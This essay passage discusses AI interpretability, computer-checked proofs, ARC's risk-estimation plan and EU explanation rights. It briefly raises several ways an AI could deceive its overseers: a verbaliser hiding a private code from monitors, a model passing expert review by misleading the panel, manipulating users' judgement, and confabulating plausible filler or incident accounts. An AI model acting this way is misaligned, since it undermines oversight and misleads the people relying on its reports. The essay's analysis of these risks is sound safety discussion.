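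Verbalisers therefore need several kinds of check. Researchers can compare cases where the text is the same but the model's state is different, as Jakkli and colleagues did. They can teach the target model facts that the verbaliser has never seen. They can give the description to a reconstructor that did not train with the verbaliser, which would expose a private code between the verbaliser and its original reconstructor. If they know in advance what they want to monitor, they can also train a simple classifier on the activations and see whether it agrees with the verbaliser. After Dingeto altered a small model's training to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations, such a classifier scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, up from 82%.

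The best way to check a one-off discovery is to test a prediction about something other than the description itself. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and in one case before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Across five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model eventually used and hardly mentioned others.

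Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. When they searched the training data, they found examples that matched the guess.

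## What people still need to understand when machines do the checking

Suppose a program could analyse any network and return the probability of a catastrophe, and everyone had good reason to trust the number. People would still have to define a catastrophe, decide what probability was low enough, and answer for the decision if it went wrong. Better analysis cannot do these things for them, and this is the most serious objection to doing without human-readable explanations. For fifty years, mathematicians have similarly accepted proofs that no person could check by hand, and AI has recently made such proofs much longer.

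### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They imagined the smallest map that would need a fifth colour and showed that it cannot exist:

1. Such a map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a particular list.
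2. For every arrangement on the list, one can shrink the map, colour the smaller version with four colours, and turn that colouring into one for the original map. The original therefore never needed a fifth colour.

A region with only three neighbours is the easiest case. You can merge it into one of them, colour the smaller map, then restore the region. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so one of the four is left for it. Most of the nearly 2,000 arrangements were far more complicated, and a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check them all.

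The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, a proof had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through it and see that every step followed. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof. Mathematicians believed it because they believed that the machine and its program worked, which is an empirical claim, like a claim in physics. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. People have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but both rely on an authority.

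Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying a proof is a way to check whether it is correct, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs but did not change what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians had always made empirical assumptions. Anyone who multiplies two long numbers on paper, for instance, assumes they copied the digits correctly.

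These replies are convincing about correctness, and the case for the theorem later became stronger. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole proof for Coq, a program that checks each logical step. Mathematicians then had to trust one widely used, general-purpose checker instead of programs written for this proof alone. But neither reply addresses understanding. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston suggested that the controversy arose mainly because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and a thousand hours of computing had not helped them. He thought doubts about the theorem had little to do with it.

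### Thirteen million lines about Fermat

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long. A reviewer had found a serious gap in an earlier version, and Wiles took a year to repair it. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of the proof for the proof checker Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic, the Lean version has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take five months.

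Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people contributed no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. A sceptic can know that the theorem is true without reading the proof, but needs to confirm that this line means what Fermat meant, that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, and that the checker works.

Checkers sometimes fail. In September, the security company Trail of Bits described a bug that had let Lean accept a bogus proof of the same theorem. According to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and a patch is now available. Anthropic's proof also passed two independent external checkers, so the bug is no reason to doubt it. But the bug does support Tymoczko's claim that confidence in a computer proof depends partly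 on evidence about software.

The agents themselves relied on readable text. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state. They succeeded on a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which and described each one in ordinary language, so agents could find and reuse earlier work.

Part of the proof depends on work by the mathematician Barry Mazur. Lean had accepted the steps in that part, but the certificate of correctness also didn't show which of Mazur's arguments they followed. About five hours after the agents had finished the part, a remark from a human reviewer prompted one of them to reread it and find out. The agent concluded that the proof used an argument from 1977 and not a different one from 1978.

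Anthropic suggests that formal proofs may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with the results that AI produces, but it does not think such proofs should replace explanations that people can understand.

### What a human account added

In July 2026, the AI model Claude Fable helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, and the disproof was short enough for anyone to check. The conjecture is about maps that turn a set of numbers into another set of the same size using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map is reversible if one can always recover the inputs from the outputs. According to the conjecture, a map that is reversible near every point (strictly, one whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant) must be reversible overall.

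Fable's counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns three. One of its formulas is

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

This gives 0 for the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). For the second, it gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Each of the other two formulas also gives the same result for all three inputs, so you can't tell from the output alone which input produced it. Another short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map is reversible near every point.

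The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that when he woke up, someone had already checked the result in Lean. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it with a different proof checker, Isabelle.

Mathematicians still wanted to know why the counterexample worked. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao remarked that it looks like a massive miracle when presented as bare formulas. The determinant could have had about 1,300 terms that varied with the inputs, and all of them had to cancel, though each of the three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

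Other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote using simpler tools. The map turns out to be multiplication in disguise. It multiplies a linear expression by a quadratic one to give a cubic, such as

(t − 1) × (t − 2)(t − 3).

Three different pairs of factors give the same cubic, so someone who sees only the cubic can't tell whether the linear factor was t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3. But if they know it was close to t − 1, they can rule out the other two. So if the two factors share no root and we fix their scaling, the multiplication can be reversed near a known pair of factors, but not in general.

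This construction begins with five numbers, so Tao imposed two conditions to leave three. He then had to show that the inputs that meet both conditions form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. His account explains most of the surprising result, but he proved this step by calculation and admitted that he had no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

Nobody needed this account to be confident in the counterexample, but it lets mathematicians see why there are exactly three matching inputs, and it may suggest where to look for similar maps. It also passes a test that a merely plausible story would fail, because following the construction to the end gives Fable's formulas, apart from trivial changes of variable. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, also looked for an explanation because the AI had not provided one. They could explain which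 combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but not their coefficients.

Tao's account is about the map, and Fable may have found the map in an entirely different way. If someone offered the account as a description of Fable's reasoning, it could be a rationalisation, however good the mathematics. Interpretability research differs in that people usually want to know about the process inside the network.

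### Safety has no one-line statement

The comparison with mathematics fails because nobody can yet write "this model will not cause a catastrophe" in a form that a program could check.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | "This model will not cause a catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|
| What people have to read | One line about whole numbers | A definition of catastrophe that nobody has written |
| Cases covered | All positive whole numbers | Everything users might type, which developers know only from samples |
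| Best result a machine could return | A proof | Probably an estimate |
| If the statement is wrong | A reader can compare it with the original theorem | People might not find out until something goes wrong |

Some obvious definitions of a safe output fail. A program that flags dangerous instructions would flag a chemistry textbook and miss a plot spread over a thousand harmless-looking emails. A program that counts deaths would have to predict each output's effects on the world. If an output counts as safe when a panel of experts would approve of it after a month's study, a model could pass by misleading the panel.

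In a personal account published by the Alignment Research Center, one of its researchers explains that the center's plan for estimating catastrophic risk needs a mathematically exact function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. The function could be far too slow to use in practice, but someone has to define it. The researcher writes that they have spent "very little time" on this recently and consider it the most neglected part of the agenda.

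The researcher prefers an AI that keeps its users safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future selves. Developers would have to reward actions that make the world better in the user's eventual judgement without also rewarding actions that manipulate that judgement. The researcher considers this a real technical problem and expects it will be years before they can test solutions. Even if researchers proved the matching sampling principle, they could still end up accurately estimating the wrong quantity.

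Mistakes of this kind are harder to catch than mistakes in a proof. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem also wrote some false statements, and other agents caught several early. Any they missed would have wasted time but could not have damaged the result, because a checker that works properly won't accept a proof of a false statement. But if someone defined a catastrophe badly, an estimator would still return an accurate probability for that definition.

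Narrower requirements can be exact. A bank might insist that changing only an applicant's postcode must never change the decision. A program could test this without producing anything people could read, and the hypothetical loan model from the beginning would fail. But someone has to decide that the postcode should not matter, perhaps because it is closely linked to ethnicity. A home insurer might reasonably want it to matter, because some districts flood. In such cases, people can leave the computation to machines, but they have to understand the requirement well enough to argue about it. If a requirement involves a concept that only machines have, people may first have to learn it, as chess grandmasters did with AlphaZero's concepts.

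### Reasons and mechanisms in law

Courts expect judges to give reasons for their decisions, but don't ask what happened in their brains. Written reasons can let the losing side appeal and commit the court to treating similar cases alike, even if the judge began with a hunch.

An applicant can also hold a bank to the reasons it gives. If the bank rejects someone for low income, it implies that a higher income would have helped. In the loan example, even £60,000 would not have been enough. The applicant could show this by having the bank rerun the application with that income, without knowing anything about neurons. A reason therefore has to describe accurately how the decision depends on the facts, even if it doesn't describe the mechanism.

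European law mostly asks for reasons. *Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act, in the consolidated text of July 2026, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from whoever used an AI system to make a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when three conditions hold:

- The decision relies on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Systems for critical infrastructure are an exception.
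- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 does not mention weights, activations or any other part of a mechanism. It does not explicitly require an explanation to be faithful, though a false one would hardly be meaningful. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An estimate of how often a model makes mistakes would not enable someone to challenge a particular decision effectively.

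The right under Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act, but it has little practical use yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date. When the postponement was still a proposal, Commission slides included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) explained that Article 86 would have no practical effect until the classification rules applied, because no system would count as high-risk before then.

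The EU AI Act will not cover a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that keeps using an unchanged older system may therefore not owe a rejected applicant an explanation under Article 86, even in 2028. Public authorities and their suppliers, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

Data protection law already gives some people a similar right. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. The table of loan scores does something close to this. Under the ruling,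 the explanation must be both faithful and readable, but it does not have to describe how the software works inside.

### Do machines face a stricter standard than people?

If people often invent their reasons, it may seem unfair to demand better from machines. John Zerilli and colleagues made this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They suspect that people expect too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, a reply to them, sets out their reasoning in three steps:

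1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to worry about this.

Zerilli and colleagues think transparency matters, and they recommend explaining an algorithm's decision as people explain their own, by giving aims and reasons rather than describing internal workings. Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly argue that exposing an algorithm's inner workings is not the best way to make its decisions fair or easy to contest.

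The experiments on stockings and swapped photographs partly support the first step. Hill accepts that step for the sake of argument and disputes the second, arguing that we tolerate hidden processes in people because those processes are stable, much the same in everyone, and reasonably safe. A loan officer may not know their real motives, but we know from centuries of experience what kinds of motive to expect. AI systems, by contrast, change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals.

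Hill gives discrimination as an example. People will go on being racist in familiar ways, while an AI system might discriminate in new ways that nobody thinks to look for. If it can also produce plausible reasons afterwards, as people do, those reasons make the problem worse by hiding it.

This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully support Hill's conclusion. It applies to some systems less than others, since a simple credit model that a bank has used unchanged for ten years may be more predictable than the staff it replaced. The reply does show that unfamiliar systems need more assurance, but transparency is only one way to provide it. If the Alignment Research Center's estimates worked, they could provide assurance without making a model more transparent to people.

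A simpler argument for asking more of machines is that we can test them more thoroughly. A bank can rerun its model with a different postcode in seconds, but it cannot wipe a loan officer's memory and present the same applicant again. Machines also lack one of the ordinary incentives to be careful, and the people who use them have to bear the reputational risk instead. According to Fortune, Buzzard observed that language models tend to fill gaps in proofs with plausible filler because, unlike a colleague, they have no reputation to lose by being wrong.

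### Explaining an incident to the public

Reasons are not much use when a system malfunctions, because there may be no good reason for what it did. People then want to know what went wrong, whether it could happen again and who should have prevented it.

Anthropic's 2026 investigation of Claude Opus 4.6's answers in Russian is a small example. A verbaliser pointed the researchers towards the cause, but the explanation most people would want is that some training examples had a translated question and an untranslated answer. This explanation is short and does not mention activations, anyone with access to the data can check it, and it suggests a repair. Retraining the model without those examples would be a strong test of whether they were the whole cause.

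Engineers might not need even that much. Under the Alignment Research Center's plan, they could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a fault without learning where the fault came from. But the public would still have reason to ask whether the same carelessly prepared data had caused other problems, which they could not tell from the lower probability.

Anthropic chose to publish its findings about the faulty answers in Russian, which were a minor matter. After a serious incident, outsiders may not be able to rely on a company's goodwill. The July 2026 regulation lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep relevant data, give access to their AI systems and explain them. Its inspectors can question staff and record the answers. If the Office finds that a company has broken the rules, the Office must publish its decision.

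The regulation also provides for fines if a company replies to the AI Office with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Information can be incorrect without anyone having lied, so a company that passed on a model's own fluent account of an incident might be fined if the model had confabulated it.
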